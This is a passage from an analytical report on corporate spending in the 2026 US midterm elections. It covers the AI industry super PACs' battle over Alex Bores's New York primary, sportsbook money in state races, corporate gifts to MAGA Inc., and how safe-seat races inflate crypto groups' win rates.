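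Reuters reported that groups linked to the two companies or their executives had spent more than $23 million on two competing Democrats "in June alone." Both the period and the number of candidates are wrong, because the money was spent over the whole race and all of it was about Bores. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, gives the same figure for messages supporting or opposing him throughout the race, and it matches the sum of Jobs and Democracy PAC's $15 million and Think Big's $8.2 million. The two groups had already spent about $7.2 million by 4 June, so roughly $16 million came after that date.

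Using White's figure of $13.2 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC gives a total for the two networks almost equal to Sledge's lower count of $21.3 million. The counts therefore differ over Public First's spending, possibly because the databases treat late or amended filings differently.

### The advertisements

Think Big argued in an early advertisement against Bores that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Another attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company that works with federal immigration authorities. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work with those authorities, and he sent Leading the Future a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of making false statements.

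Vlasto defended the choice of subject in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), saying immigration would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary. Like Fairshake, his group used whatever might move voters. The attack was odd for Leading the Future because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

Bores's rivals also attacked him over the money supporting him, presenting him as a pawn in a fight between companies. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy who was also running, told him in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Bores replied that the dispute was about whether to regulate powerful companies. Public First's support may have made that argument harder to believe, but it also paid for advertisements that made him better known.

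### A win for Lasher

Lasher won the 23 June primary with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, with Schlossberg a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, but outside spending on the two sides was nearly even. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million on Lasher, who also had endorsements from Nadler and the governor, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Adding Think Big's spending gives about $18 million, compared with the $19 million that outside groups spent for Bores. Because the funding was so close and Lasher was the favorite, his win is weaker evidence that Public First's money failed than the AI groups' spending alone would suggest.

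Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets told Reuters that the primary was basically "two AI groups having it out with each other" and that the candidates were secondary. Lasher's record supports this view. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, even though Lasher, the likely winner, had also sponsored it. Carson said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way." Bores still mattered to Public First as a symbol, because electing him would have let it claim to have put a leading advocate of AI regulation in Congress. But both networks were mainly trying to send a message to other politicians.

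### What each side concluded

Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory," because his side had shown how much money it could raise. He also said pressure from Public First had pushed OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. That pressure may have contributed, but OpenAI's own employees were also objecting. Kovacevich was unconvinced by Carson's account. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

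Leading the Future, which had opposed Bores, said little about his defeat. Its election-night statement did not name him and promised support for "strong and smart guardrails." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors regulation, took the omission as a sign that Leading the Future knew it had not caused the defeat. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and that the backlash had brought him close to winning.

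Bores's rise is evidence that the attack didn't destroy his candidacy, but backlash is only one explanation for it. He also had $19 million of advertising in his favor, which would raise almost any little-known candidate in the polls. Voters may not have been thinking much about AI. In a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although its importance had grown faster than that of any other.

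Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher's moratorium on data centers could hurt the industry more. This is a serious criticism from someone who shares the group's optimism about AI. Copying Fairshake also had a weakness, because Fairshake's threats depended on politicians having little to gain by resisting. A state lawmaker watching this primary would have learned that an attack from Leading the Future could bring national attention and more than twice as much money in return.

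Carson said he would "welcome another fight like Bores" and named a congressional race in Colorado as a possibility. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. Two days after the primary, the group announced $600,000 in support of Jay Feely, a Republican running for the House in Arizona.

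## Online betting companies and Win for America

Online betting companies spent most of their political money at the state level. Legum (2026), in *Online sportsbooks bet $136 million on state politics during 2026 midterms*, used federal records and those of all 50 states to count at least $136 million spent on state elections during the cycle. More than $80 million of it went first to Win for America, a super PAC that copied Fairshake's method of backing friendly candidates in both parties. Its money came from four online sportsbooks: DraftKings, FanDuel, Fanatics and bet365.

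### Why sportsbooks care about state law

Congress has mostly left sports betting to the states since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had barred most states from allowing it. Sports betting is now legal in 39 states, and more than 30 allow it online, according to *Why sportsbooks are pouring $80 million into the midterms* (Adkins and Scribner, 2026).

State lawmakers decide whether sportsbooks may open, which bets they may offer and what share of their revenue the state takes. Each percentage point added to the tax rate would cost a sportsbook with $1 billion a year in taxable revenue another $10 million a year, so spending a few million dollars on legislative races can be a cheap way to prevent an increase. States have come to rely on their share of the revenue. They collected $3.74 billion from sports betting in 2025, up from $138 million in 2019, partly because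 more of them had legalized it.

The companies' goals vary by state. In Georgia and Texas, where sports betting is still illegal, they want legislators to allow it. In Pennsylvania, they fought a tax increase in 2025. Massachusetts has considered banning proposition bets, which are bets on events within a game, such as how many points one player scores, according to Hello Rookie's *DraftKings, FanDuel, and Fanatics Form $43M Super PAC*. Two weeks before the election, Hughes (2026) reported in *DraftKings, FanDuel-backed super PAC spending $8M to sway New York legislative races* that the companies were spending $8 million on those races to try to block new rules and expand online gambling. Legum adds that they wanted some states with legal sports betting to allow online casino games.

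A Win for America spokesperson quoted by Claypool said the companies were looking for candidates who would "thoughtfully approach regulation" and protect the jobs and tax revenue that legal betting brings. Tax revenue is a real argument for legalizing betting, but it doesn't settle how heavily a state should tax it, which was the issue in several of the disputes behind the spending.

### Who paid for Win for America

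Adkins and Scribner took the following figures from the super PAC's FEC filings. They are running totals, after any refunds.

| Company | Through March 2026 | Through June | Through September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DraftKings | $19.5 million | $34 million | $39.15 million |
| FanDuel | $19.5 million | $27 million | $27 million |
| bet365 | None | $5.5 million | $8 million |
| Fanatics | $4 million | $5.5 million | $6.5 million |
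| Total | $43 million | $72 million | $80.65 million |

News reports in the spring gave different totals. Schleifer and Vogel (2026), in *Sports Betting Industry Spends $41 Million to Influence Elections*, seem to have counted only gifts made between January and March, which would leave out the $2 million that DraftKings gave in November 2025. Axios' *DraftKings, FanDuel, Fanatics, Bet365 fund sports gambling super PAC* (2026) put the total at about $48 million on 9 April, citing two unnamed sources. That figure probably includes gifts from early April, because bet365 gave its first $4 million that month. The filings support a total of $43 million at the end of March, which is also Public Citizen's figure.

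The companies gave $29 million between April and June but less than $9 million in the next three months, and FanDuel gave nothing after May. This timing is consistent with a campaign aimed largely at primaries, because states such as Pennsylvania and Georgia had held theirs by the end of May.

Public Citizen counted $46 million from all betting companies through March, slightly more than Win for America received. Most of the difference went to party-aligned groups. FanDuel gave $500,000 to each of four super PACs, one for each party in each chamber of Congress. DraftKings gave $500,000 to the Senate Republican super PAC and, according to Claypool's list, nothing to the other three.

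Online betting companies had given $76 million by the end of June. Contributions to Win for America over the summer bring their total to about $85 million, more than a fifth of the $391 million that crypto, AI and betting companies had given by October.

### How the money reached state candidates

Win for America passed on nearly everything it raised, sending $56.5 million to the American Conservative Fund, an affiliate PAC that supports Republicans, and $20.15 million to American Future, which supports Democrats. The two transfers equal 95 percent of the companies' gifts. The Republican affiliate may have received more because Republicans control the legislatures in several of the states where the industry most wanted new laws, including Georgia and Texas.

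The affiliates bought some advertising themselves and funded committees in particular states. By the end of September, the American Conservative Fund had sent $9.92 million to a Georgia committee and $3.5 million to one in Texas. It was also the only funder of Win for Pennsylvania.

DraftKings and FanDuel each also spent about $15 million or more outside Win for America. According to Legum, DraftKings gave $56.2 million directly to political groups, including Win for America, and FanDuel gave $41.8 million. The Sports Betting Alliance, the sportsbooks' trade group, spent another $21.7 million without disclosing how much came from each member. Together with what Fanatics and bet365 gave Win for America, these sums come to $134 million, close to Legum's total of $136 million.

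The money went toward supporting or opposing 948 candidates in 36 states, for offices including state legislator, governor and school superintendent. Legum puts spending on candidates at $107 million, or about $113,000 each on average. That amount can pay for much of a state legislative campaign, though it would hardly matter in a contested US Senate race. In the 2024 cycle the industry spent only about $4 million on state candidates, because it put almost all its money into a ballot measure to legalize online sports betting in Missouri.

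### How state money enters a federal count

Win for America files with the FEC, so Public Citizen counts the sportsbooks' donations to it as federal money, although the companies meant nearly all of it for state races. The two affiliates are also federal committees, but Legum found that they reported their spending under vague labels such as "non-federal" media production and placement. Their filings therefore show how much DraftKings gave but not which state senators benefited. A count of spending on federal candidates, such as the one White keeps for crypto and AI, would leave out almost all of this money.

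State filings supply only some of the missing information. Win for Pennsylvania's reports to the state don't break down its spending by candidate, so Legum used the advertising records that television stations file with the Federal Communications Commission to work out what the group spent on one race.

Public Citizen's betting figure greatly overstates what the companies spent on congressional elections. It also leaves out about $55 million that they spent on state elections without using Win for America.

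Aaron McKean, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, said such chains of committees leave voters less informed. He wants Pennsylvania to copy Arizona and Alaska, which require political groups to disclose the original source of their money. Federal courts have upheld both states' laws.

### The Pennsylvania Senate primaries

The fullest example of this spending is three Republican primaries for the Pennsylvania Senate on 19 May 2026, in which sportsbooks spent money to defend the incumbents and another part of the gambling industry tried to unseat them with its own spending.

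The other side made its money from skill games, slot-like machines that have spread through the state's bars, corner stores and social clubs over the past decade. Their makers say the machines don't meet the state's legal definition of gambling and help small businesses survive. Opponents consider them unregulated gambling that competes with casinos without paying the gambling tax casinos pay.

In 2025 Pennsylvania's budget was more than 120 days late. Legislators needed money for public transit and other services, and they considered a tax on skill games. According to Spotlight PA (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, Pace-O-Matic, a leading developer of the machines, supported a rate of 16 percent of gross revenue, while top Senate Republicans wanted 35 percent and Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, wanted 52 percent. As the delay went on, legislators also discussed raising the 36 percent tax on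 sports betting, but sportsbooks lobbied successfully against the increase. Legislators did not tax skill games either, though Shapiro called them "unfinished business" (Caruso and Huangpu, 2025, *Skill games avoid regulation again in Pa. as gambling lobby war intensifies*).

The legislature would have to find new revenue again in 2026, so each industry had reason to hope the other would pay. The sportsbooks also had allies to protect, such as State Senator Chris Gebhard, who had helped keep the betting tax increase out of the budget. The Sports Betting Alliance bought advertisements thanking him. Gebhard had also introduced a bill that the skill-games industry opposed.

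Pace-O-Matic had once been a major donor to the state's Republicans. By 2026 it was funding Citizens Alliance, a conservative group known for backing primary challengers against Republican incumbents. Besides Gebhard, the group targeted Lisa Baker and Camera Bartolotta, who were also members or allies of the Senate's Republican leadership. Citizens Alliance attacked their records in advertisements and gave money directly to their opponents. *Skill games, sports betting interests are spending millions* (Caruso, 2026) found that Pace-O-Matic's executives and its PAC had supplied 98 percent of the $1.5 million the group's political committee had raised that year. The company also gave $1.3 million to the group's federal super PAC.

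Sportsbooks paid to defend the incumbents through three committees. Win for America funded the American Conservative Fund, which funded Win for Pennsylvania. All three registered within a few weeks of one another, listing the same northern Virginia address and the same person's name. A voter who saw Win for Pennsylvania's name on an advertisement would have had to trace its funding through the other two committees to find DraftKings or FanDuel.

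By mid-May the two sides had spent $8.1 million, about 60 percent of it from the sportsbooks. After the primary, Caruso reported that Win for Pennsylvania had spent $6.6 million, about twice what Citizens Alliance had spent against the incumbents.

Legum traced how this money was spent in Gebhard's race against Clovis Crane, a professional cowboy and horse breeder. Win for Pennsylvania spent $654,835 on television and up to $99,000 on online advertisements, while Crane's campaign raised about $550,000 in total. None of the advertisements mentioned gambling. The television spots praised Gebhard for supporting President Trump and deporting immigrants, and attacked Crane over alleged drunk-driving charges. An online advertisement accused Crane of voting against Trump in Republican primaries, although he was an independent at the time and couldn't vote in them.

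All three incumbents won. Gebhard beat Crane by 35 points, which suggests he would have won without the sportsbooks, and he effectively kept his seat that day because no Democrat was running (Spotlight PA, 2026). Bartolotta beat Al Buchtan by only 53 percent to 47 percent, according to RealClearPennsylvania's *The Skill Games Lobby Came for My Home District's State Senator* (2026). If betting money saved any of the three, it was probably Bartolotta. Known advertising for Gebhard made up only about a ninth of Win for Pennsylvania's spending, so most of the money probably went to the other two races. Mailers and other costs that don't appear in broadcast records could account for part of the difference.

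Candidates on both sides disliked how much outside groups had spent. Gebhard asked whether third-party money was good for Pennsylvania, even though much of it was helping him. Tyler Meyers, a counselor and Army veteran running against Baker with support from Citizens Alliance, said it was "ridiculous" that someone like him needed a group like that to run at all.

In July, Pennsylvania's high court ruled that unregulated skill games were unlawful. It paused its order until October so that legislators could legalize, regulate and tax the machines, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The ruling hurt the skill-games industry more than the primaries had. It may also have helped the sportsbooks, because a legislature that can tax skill games has less need to raise the tax on sports betting.

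### Georgia, Alabama and Nebraska

In Georgia, the industry was trying to open a new market. According to *Sports Betting Alliance Members Betting On Georgia* (Dorson, 2026), legislators there have tried at least five times to legalize sports betting or let voters decide, and sportsbooks hope to succeed in 2027. The only larger states without legal sports betting are California and Texas, where legislators have shown little recent interest in legalizing it.

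By May the industry had spent about $10.3 million on 34 legislative races, and the candidates it backed had won or advanced in 32 of them, according to Betting in United States, a gambling site citing *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. Spending in the state had reached $12.5 million by late August. Most of that money came from the Republican affiliate's Georgia committee, but American Future had spent more than $2.2 million on Democratic incumbents by May (Hoodline, 2026). Dar'shun Kendrick, one of those Democrats, said her campaign did not know how the group chose whom to support.

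The record of 32 out of 34 is less impressive than it looks because incumbents usually win their primaries, and some of the candidates who advanced still had to win another vote. The number of races may matter more. Georgia's constitution bans most gambling, and amending it takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber before the question goes to voters. If legislators take that route, the industry will need support from both parties, which could explain why it helped so many candidates.

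A group funded by FanDuel and DraftKings spent more than $2.2 million on advertisements against Rusty Glover, a Republican opponent of gambling who was running for the Alabama state senate near Mobile. The district has fewer than 150,000 residents, so the group spent more than $14 per resident. It also sent more than a dozen mailers and made many phone calls, according to Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz Flood Cash to State Races* (2026). Glover was used to very cheap campaigns, and few state legislative candidates could raise enough money to respond to an attack on this scale.

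Friendly legislators can't always deliver what the industry wants, because some changes also need voters' approval. On 3 November, Nebraska voters rejected two proposals to expand sports betting, as Law360's *Sports And Betting On The Ballot* reported. *Mixed results for US gaming stakeholders as Democrats sweep midterms* (Nordland, 2026) described the day's results as mixed for gambling companies locally and unlikely to change much nationally in the short term.

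### Prediction markets

The sportsbooks' newest rivals are prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. Their users buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if a particular event happens, such as a team winning a game. A contract that costs 60 cents and pays $1 implies a 60 percent chance of winning. For the customer, buying a contract is much like placing a bet, but federal officials argue that states have no power to regulate the contracts.

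If the courts accept that argument, state betting laws would not apply to prediction markets, which could then offer sports contracts even in states that ban sports betting. Sportsbooks, which spent heavily to obtain state licenses, would face competitors that don't need them. DraftKings and FanDuel have partly protected themselves by opening their own prediction markets.

Many state officials side with the sportsbooks in this dispute, for their own reasons. In a July letter, a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general called prediction markets "a new form of casino" and said states could regulate them under their traditional power over gambling, according to Spotlight PA's *Could PA insiders profit from political prediction markets?* (2026). Donald Trump Jr. had reportedly urged Republican attorneys general in March to back off, but Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday signed the letter anyway.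 A federal appeals court sided with the states in late August.

The Supreme Court is likely to make the final decision. Nordland reported that the gambling industry expects this too, rather than action by Congress, at least in the short term. The election could still matter later, because the Trump administration has strongly supported prediction markets and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

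Prediction markets gave far less to election groups than sportsbooks did. In June, Polymarket's parent company, Blockratize, gave $1 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the super PAC for House Republicans, according to Reuters. Polymarket also gave $10,000. Reuters' August article on the industry's spending mentions no gift from Kalshi.

Public Citizen's published betting total of $76 million appears to include $1 million from Polymarket. Public Citizen counted $45.6 million through March, and sportsbooks gave Win for America $29 million in the next quarter. Adding Polymarket's $1 million brings the sum to $75.6 million, which rounds to $76 million.

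Polymarket's one large gift is weak evidence of a strategy, but giving to a congressional group makes sense for a company that wants federal law to override state gambling rules. The sportsbooks depend on state licenses and spent their money on state legislatures instead. Backing Republicans has not helped Polymarket so far, since they lost the House five months later.

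## Corporate gifts to MAGA Inc. and the share of older industries

Companies outside crypto, tech and betting gave $346 million of the $737 million in Public Citizen's October count, or 47 percent. Between the March and October counts, they added about $123 million, while crypto, tech and betting companies added $97 million. MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, received more corporate money than any other recipient in Public Citizen's count.

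### How much MAGA Inc. received

MAGA Inc. began in 2022 by supporting candidates Trump had endorsed in the midterms. It then became the main super PAC behind his 2024 campaign and raised $410 million. Claypool found that it had raised another $342 million for the 2026 cycle by the end of March, including $120.6 million (35 percent) from companies. That was 23 percent of everything companies had given by then.

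By October, MAGA Inc.'s share of corporate giving had fallen to 19 percent, according to Common Dreams. That works out to about $140 million, so the group received about $20 million from companies after March, while other committees received about $200 million.

MAGA Inc. may have been behind Fairshake in corporate gifts in March. Claypool's June report likely left out about $47 million in company gifts to Fairshake. If so, companies had given Fairshake about $130 million by March, slightly more than they had given MAGA Inc.

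Even so, the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) found that MAGA Inc. had raised five times the previous record for super PACs supporting a president in the year after his election. Super PACs supporting Joe Biden set that record with $57 million, when nearly everyone expected him to run again, whereas the Constitution bars Trump from another term. Donors of $1 million or more supplied 96 percent of MAGA Inc.'s money.

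### The donors

The table shows some of the largest corporate gifts through March, grouped by industry from Claypool's list.

| Industry | Corporate donors to MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|
| Crypto | Crypto.com, $35 million; Blockchain.com, $5 million; Gemini, $4.4 million |
| Oil and gas | Energy Transfer, $12.5 million; Continental Resources, $1 million |
| Health | Two companies linked to Tiger Biosciences, $7.5 million; UnitedHealthcare, $5 million |
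| Home loans | United Wholesale Mortgage, $5.8 million |
| AI and tech | Tools for Humanity, $5 million; RapidX Labs, $1 million |
| Tobacco | Reynolds American, $3 million |
| Food | Florida Crystals, $2 million; Taylor Fresh Foods, $1 million |
| Firearms | Alpha Foxtrot, $2 million |

Crypto companies gave MAGA Inc. $56.2 million and AI and tech companies gave it $6 million, so the newer industries supplied just over half of its corporate money. Older industries gave the other $58 million or so, which was about a quarter of what they had given to all committees by March.

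Crypto.com gave MAGA Inc. $35 million, 29 percent of the group's corporate money. According to the Brennan Center, the company's only political contribution before 2025 was $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. It sued the SEC in October 2024 over the agency's attempts to regulate it. It gave MAGA Inc. $10 million in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and another $20 million in the second half of that year, as Singh reported in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*. The remaining $5 million came in early 2026.

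Energy Transfer's chief executive, Kelcy Warren, matched the company's $12.5 million with his own money, which Public Citizen's count leaves out.

The count also leaves out the $25 million that Greg and Anna Brockman gave MAGA Inc. in September 2025, the same amount they gave Leading the Future. Their gift to MAGA Inc. was four times what all AI and tech companies had given the group by March. The count does include $5 million from Tools for Humanity, a start-up partly owned by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman later said he "would love to see money out of politics in general."

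MAGA Inc. also received more than $21 million in 2025 from Securing American Greatness, a dark money group that had supported Trump's 2024 campaign. Some of that money could have come from companies.

### Why give to a president who can't run again?

Single-industry super PACs such as Fairshake seek votes in Congress from both parties, while MAGA Inc. helps one party, whose leader appoints the heads of federal agencies. Those agencies can help a company a great deal without a vote in Congress. Energy Transfer, which built the Dakota Access Pipeline, benefits when agencies loosen oil and gas rules. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays UnitedHealthcare to cover millions of them, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which new nicotine products Reynolds may sell.

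A law such as the Clarity Act would also help every crypto company, including those that gave nothing, while an agency can help a single company, for example by dropping a lawsuit against it. A company therefore has more reason to pay for access on its own when it wants help from an agency, which may explain why companies with little in common gave to the same committee.

The Brennan Center lists individual donors who received benefits only a president could grant. Jared Isaacman gave $2 million and became the head of NASA. Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes, received a pardon weeks after his mother gave $1 million, and his pardon application mentioned her political donations. Presidents of both parties have long appointed donors as ambassadors, so the appointments are less unusual than the pardon. *How President Trump and His Administration Are Benefiting MAGA Inc. Super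 PAC Donors*, published in September 2026 by the left-leaning Center for American Progress Action, makes the broader charge that donors were receiving contracts, pardons and favorable regulatory decisions.

A Republican administration would have treated many of these companies favorably even without the gifts. Trump campaigned on more drilling and lighter crypto rules, and oil companies have favored Republicans for decades. A policy that helps a whole industry is therefore weak evidence that a gift influenced the government, though a decision about a single company deserves more suspicion.

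MAGA Inc.'s spokesman, Alex Pfeiffer, said the group would help candidates who supported Trump's "America First agenda", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This claim was hard to judge in February, when the group had spent only $1.7 million, all of it on a House special election in Tennessee.

MAGA Inc. paid out nearly $277 million between the start of September and mid-October, according to PBS News' *Trump's political groups spend nearly $277 million in late midterm blitz* (2026). It sent $200 million to one affiliate PAC, No Going Back, and $25 million to another, Safety & Affordability. By then, the three committees had spent more than $256 million on advertising, including tens of millions to help Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas.

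On 14 October MAGA Inc. still had $164 million. That and its fall spending total about $441 million, so it must have raised roughly $100 million more after March. Companies gave only about a fifth of this. MAGA Inc. relied more on rich individuals as the vote approached, though it remained the main recipient of corporate money.

### Gemini's $10 million

On 19 June 2026 the crypto exchange Gemini gave MAGA Inc. $10 million. About three weeks earlier, the CFTC, the federal commodities regulator, had joined Gemini in asking a judge to undo part of a judgment against the exchange. The gift was more than twice what Gemini had given by the end of March and about half of what MAGA Inc. received from companies between April and mid-October.

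The case went back to 2017, when the CFTC was reviewing a proposed bitcoin futures contract, which would let traders bet on bitcoin's future price. The agency wanted to know whether anyone could easily manipulate the contract. In June 2022 it sued Gemini, accusing it of making false or misleading statements to CFTC staff during that review.

Gemini settled with the CFTC on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office. Under a court-approved consent order, the company paid a $5 million penalty and accepted a permanent injunction. Ian McGinley, then the CFTC's director of enforcement, said the result sent "a strong message", according to the agency's *Release Number 9031-25*.

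Sixteen months later, the CFTC said it should never have sued. In its announcement of the joint motion, the agency said it had relied largely on a whistleblower it knew lacked credibility, and that Gemini had itself been a victim of fraud (CFTC, 2026). It also said that staff had withheld evidence from one of the commissioners who voted on the complaint, and had improperly used the agency's regulatory powers to press Gemini to settle. The motion asked the judge to cancel only the parts of the order that still applied, chiefly the injunction. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that a spokesperson said Gemini would not get its $5 million back.

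Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused a joint request from Gemini and the CFTC to vacate the $5 million penalty, so the penalty and the injunction both stand, according to Faridi (2026) in *Federal Judge Rejects Gemini And CFTC Joint Bid To Vacate $5 Million*, published on 16 October. The CFTC is unlikely to be eager to enforce them, though, because it regrets bringing the case.

Gemini gave a large sum to the president's super PAC while an agency whose chairman he appoints was arguing for the company in court. This was a conflict of interest regardless of intent, because the administration still had to decide how hard to press the motion and whether to appeal if the court denied it.

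The dates can't prove that the donations led to the motion. The CFTC acted before the June gift, so the gift could have influenced that decision only if someone had promised it in advance. It could also have been a thank-you, or an attempt to keep the administration friendly on other matters. Gemini's earlier gifts came before the motion, but by then regulators were already pulling back from crypto cases in general. The SEC's separate lawsuit over Gemini Earn, a program that let customers lend out their crypto for interest, was dismissed on 23 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The CFTC cited the change in federal crypto policy as one reason for reviewing its case.

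Gemini's founders, the Winklevoss twins, also had political reasons to give. They each tried to donate $1 million in bitcoin to Trump's 2024 campaign, which had to refund the money because it exceeded the legal limit. They had also funded the Digital Freedom Fund, so another $10 million for Republicans in an election year was consistent with their earlier giving.

Better evidence would be a record of what the company and the administration said to each other before late May, or proof that the CFTC refused the same help to similar companies that hadn't donated. Brian Quintenz, Trump's original choice to run the agency, had accused the twins of lobbying the White House. But lobbying is legal, and Quintenz had lost the job, so his accusation adds to the suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

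### Koch and the cannabis companies

Older industries also gave to groups other than MAGA Inc. Koch, the family-controlled conglomerate whose businesses include oil refining, chemicals and paper, gave $20 million to Americans for Prosperity Action, the super PAC of the conservative network that the Koch brothers built.

Koch's gift to Americans for Prosperity was larger than any older company's gift to MAGA Inc. in Claypool's June report, but it had a different purpose. The group has promoted lower taxes and lighter regulation for two decades, and it backed Nikki Haley against Trump for the 2024 Republican nomination. Koch was funding a political program that its owners had long supported and that would benefit many other businesses.

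Six cannabis companies gave $11.5 million, or just under $2 million each on average. Although the legal cannabis industry is new, its position is closer to tobacco's than to crypto's. Many states allow companies to sell the drug, but federal policy still affects how easily they can use banks and how much tax they pay. Federal agencies set some of that policy, so the companies have a reason to seek the president's favor as well as votes in Congress.

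Many of the other large donors are controlled by one founder or family. Florida Crystals and Continental Resources are family companies, and Mat Ishbia controls United Wholesale Mortgage. Weissman thinks large companies used to avoid disclosed gifts partly because they feared how consumers would react. A controlling owner can take that risk without persuading many outside shareholders. UnitedHealthcare and Reynolds are more surprising donors because their parent companies are publicly traded.

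### Which party did the money help?

Claypool labels the political lean of every group that received money from the ten largest crypto, AI and betting donors. Adding other companies' gifts to MAGA Inc. gives a rough minimum for how much all corporate donors gave to groups leaning toward each party through March.

| Recipient | From the ten donors | From all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Single-industry super PACs | $170.5 million | About $176 million |
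| Republican groups | $89.1 million | At least $160 million |
| Democratic groups | $2.1 million | At least $2.1 million |
| Lean unknown | $0.5 million | About $179 million |

Republican groups received 98 percent of the money these ten donors gave to party-aligned groups. The $2.1 million for Democratic groups came entirely from Coinbase and FanDuel, which also gave to Republican groups. About $31 million of the Republican total went to the Digital Freedom Fund and the Fellowship PAC, crypto committees that Claypool classifies as Republican.

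At least 31 percent of the money from all companies went to Republican groups. The real share was probably higher, because the $179 million in the last row includes donations to congressional super PACs and other committees that Claypool's June report doesn't break down by party. Democrats could have received much of that money, but they would have needed nearly all of it to match the Republican total.

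The single-industry super PACs also favored Republicans. About 74 percent of crypto super PACs' spending on federal races helped Republicans, and Win for America sent the same share of its transfers to its Republican affiliate. According to the Americans for Tax Fairness analysis covered by Fortune (2026), the 50 billionaire families who gave the most had directed about 79 percent of their personal giving to the Republican side by 1 March, and MAGA Inc. was the largest recipient, with $89 million.

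Companies may have favored Republicans as much for their power as for their ideology, since the party held the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout the cycle. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so companies that mainly wanted access will have a reason to give them more. But Trump will run the agencies until January 2029, so donors who want help from regulators will still have to deal with his administration.

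Any partisan tally is uncertain because both parties' main congressional super PACs receive dark money from linked nonprofits. Issue One, a group that campaigns for more disclosure, found that the two Republican super PACs each raised more than twice as much this way between April and June as in the previous quarter, while the Democratic super PACs had smaller increases. In June alone, the Senate Republicans' super PAC received $24.29 million from its linked nonprofit.

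## How candidates backed by these industries fared

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). In competitive general elections, crypto and AI super PACs had put most of their money behind Republicans. By the next morning, White had results for twelve of these races, and candidates the industries backed had lost nine. But Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, reported that it had won more than nine in ten of its races.

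### Fairshake's 92 percent

A Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. The figure covers primaries as well as the November elections. In her post-election analysis, White split the races by how close they had looked beforehand. White's *Election results* defines a race as competitive if forecasters rated it "Toss-up" or "Lean", the two categories with no clear favorite. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

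White's two groups add up to 84 wins in 92 races, so Fairshake claims two more wins and one fewer loss than she counts. She doesn't explain the gap. Unfinished races may account for part of it. Her chart of all crypto spending listed one primary and one general election without a result, and one primary winner who had left the race before November. If Fairshake counted one of these as a win and White left it out, the tally would rise to 85 of 93. The other extra win would have to come from a race that White counts as a loss, perhaps a seat where Fairshake's side won one round and lost another. This explanation is a guess, but the two overall win rates differ by only about a point.

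Fairshake's win rate is lower when primaries are excluded. The day after the election, Lang and Price (2026) reported in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that candidates backed by Fairshake had won 29 of 34 races, or 85 percent, with several still undecided. Only three of the six House candidates on whom it spent $1 million or more had won by then. These candidates did worse mainly because Fairshake spends the most on close races.

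### How safe seats raise a win rate

Suppose a super PAC spends $20 million on each of four toss-up races and its candidates win one of them, a win rate of 25 percent. It also spends $100,000 on advertising for each of 36 incumbents in safe seats, all of whom win, as they would have without the ads. The PAC can now say that it backed the winner in 37 of 40 races, or 92.5 percent. The 36 safe races cost it $3.6 million, less than 5 percent of what it spent on the toss-ups.

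Crypto's real spending followed a similar pattern. The table uses White's figures for all crypto super PACs and leaves out about $400,000 spent on the two races without a result. The rows for competitive races include a few long shots.

| Type of race | Races | Money | Outcome for crypto's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries, favorites in safe or likely seats | 49 | $28.1 million | Won all 49 |
| General elections, favorites in safe or likely seats | 31 | $10.4 million | Won all 31 |
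| Competitive primaries | 17 | $48.7 million | Won 11, lost 6 |
| Competitive general elections | 8 | $83 million | Won 1, lost 7 |

The super PACs' spending averaged about $480,000 per favored candidate and more than $5 million per competitive race. Safe races make up three quarters of the list but received less than a quarter of the money.

White's method, if anything, overstates the industry's success, because she judges spending by the result of the round in which a group spent it. Four candidates in safe or likely seats won their primaries with crypto's help and then lost in November, but she still counts their primaries as wins.

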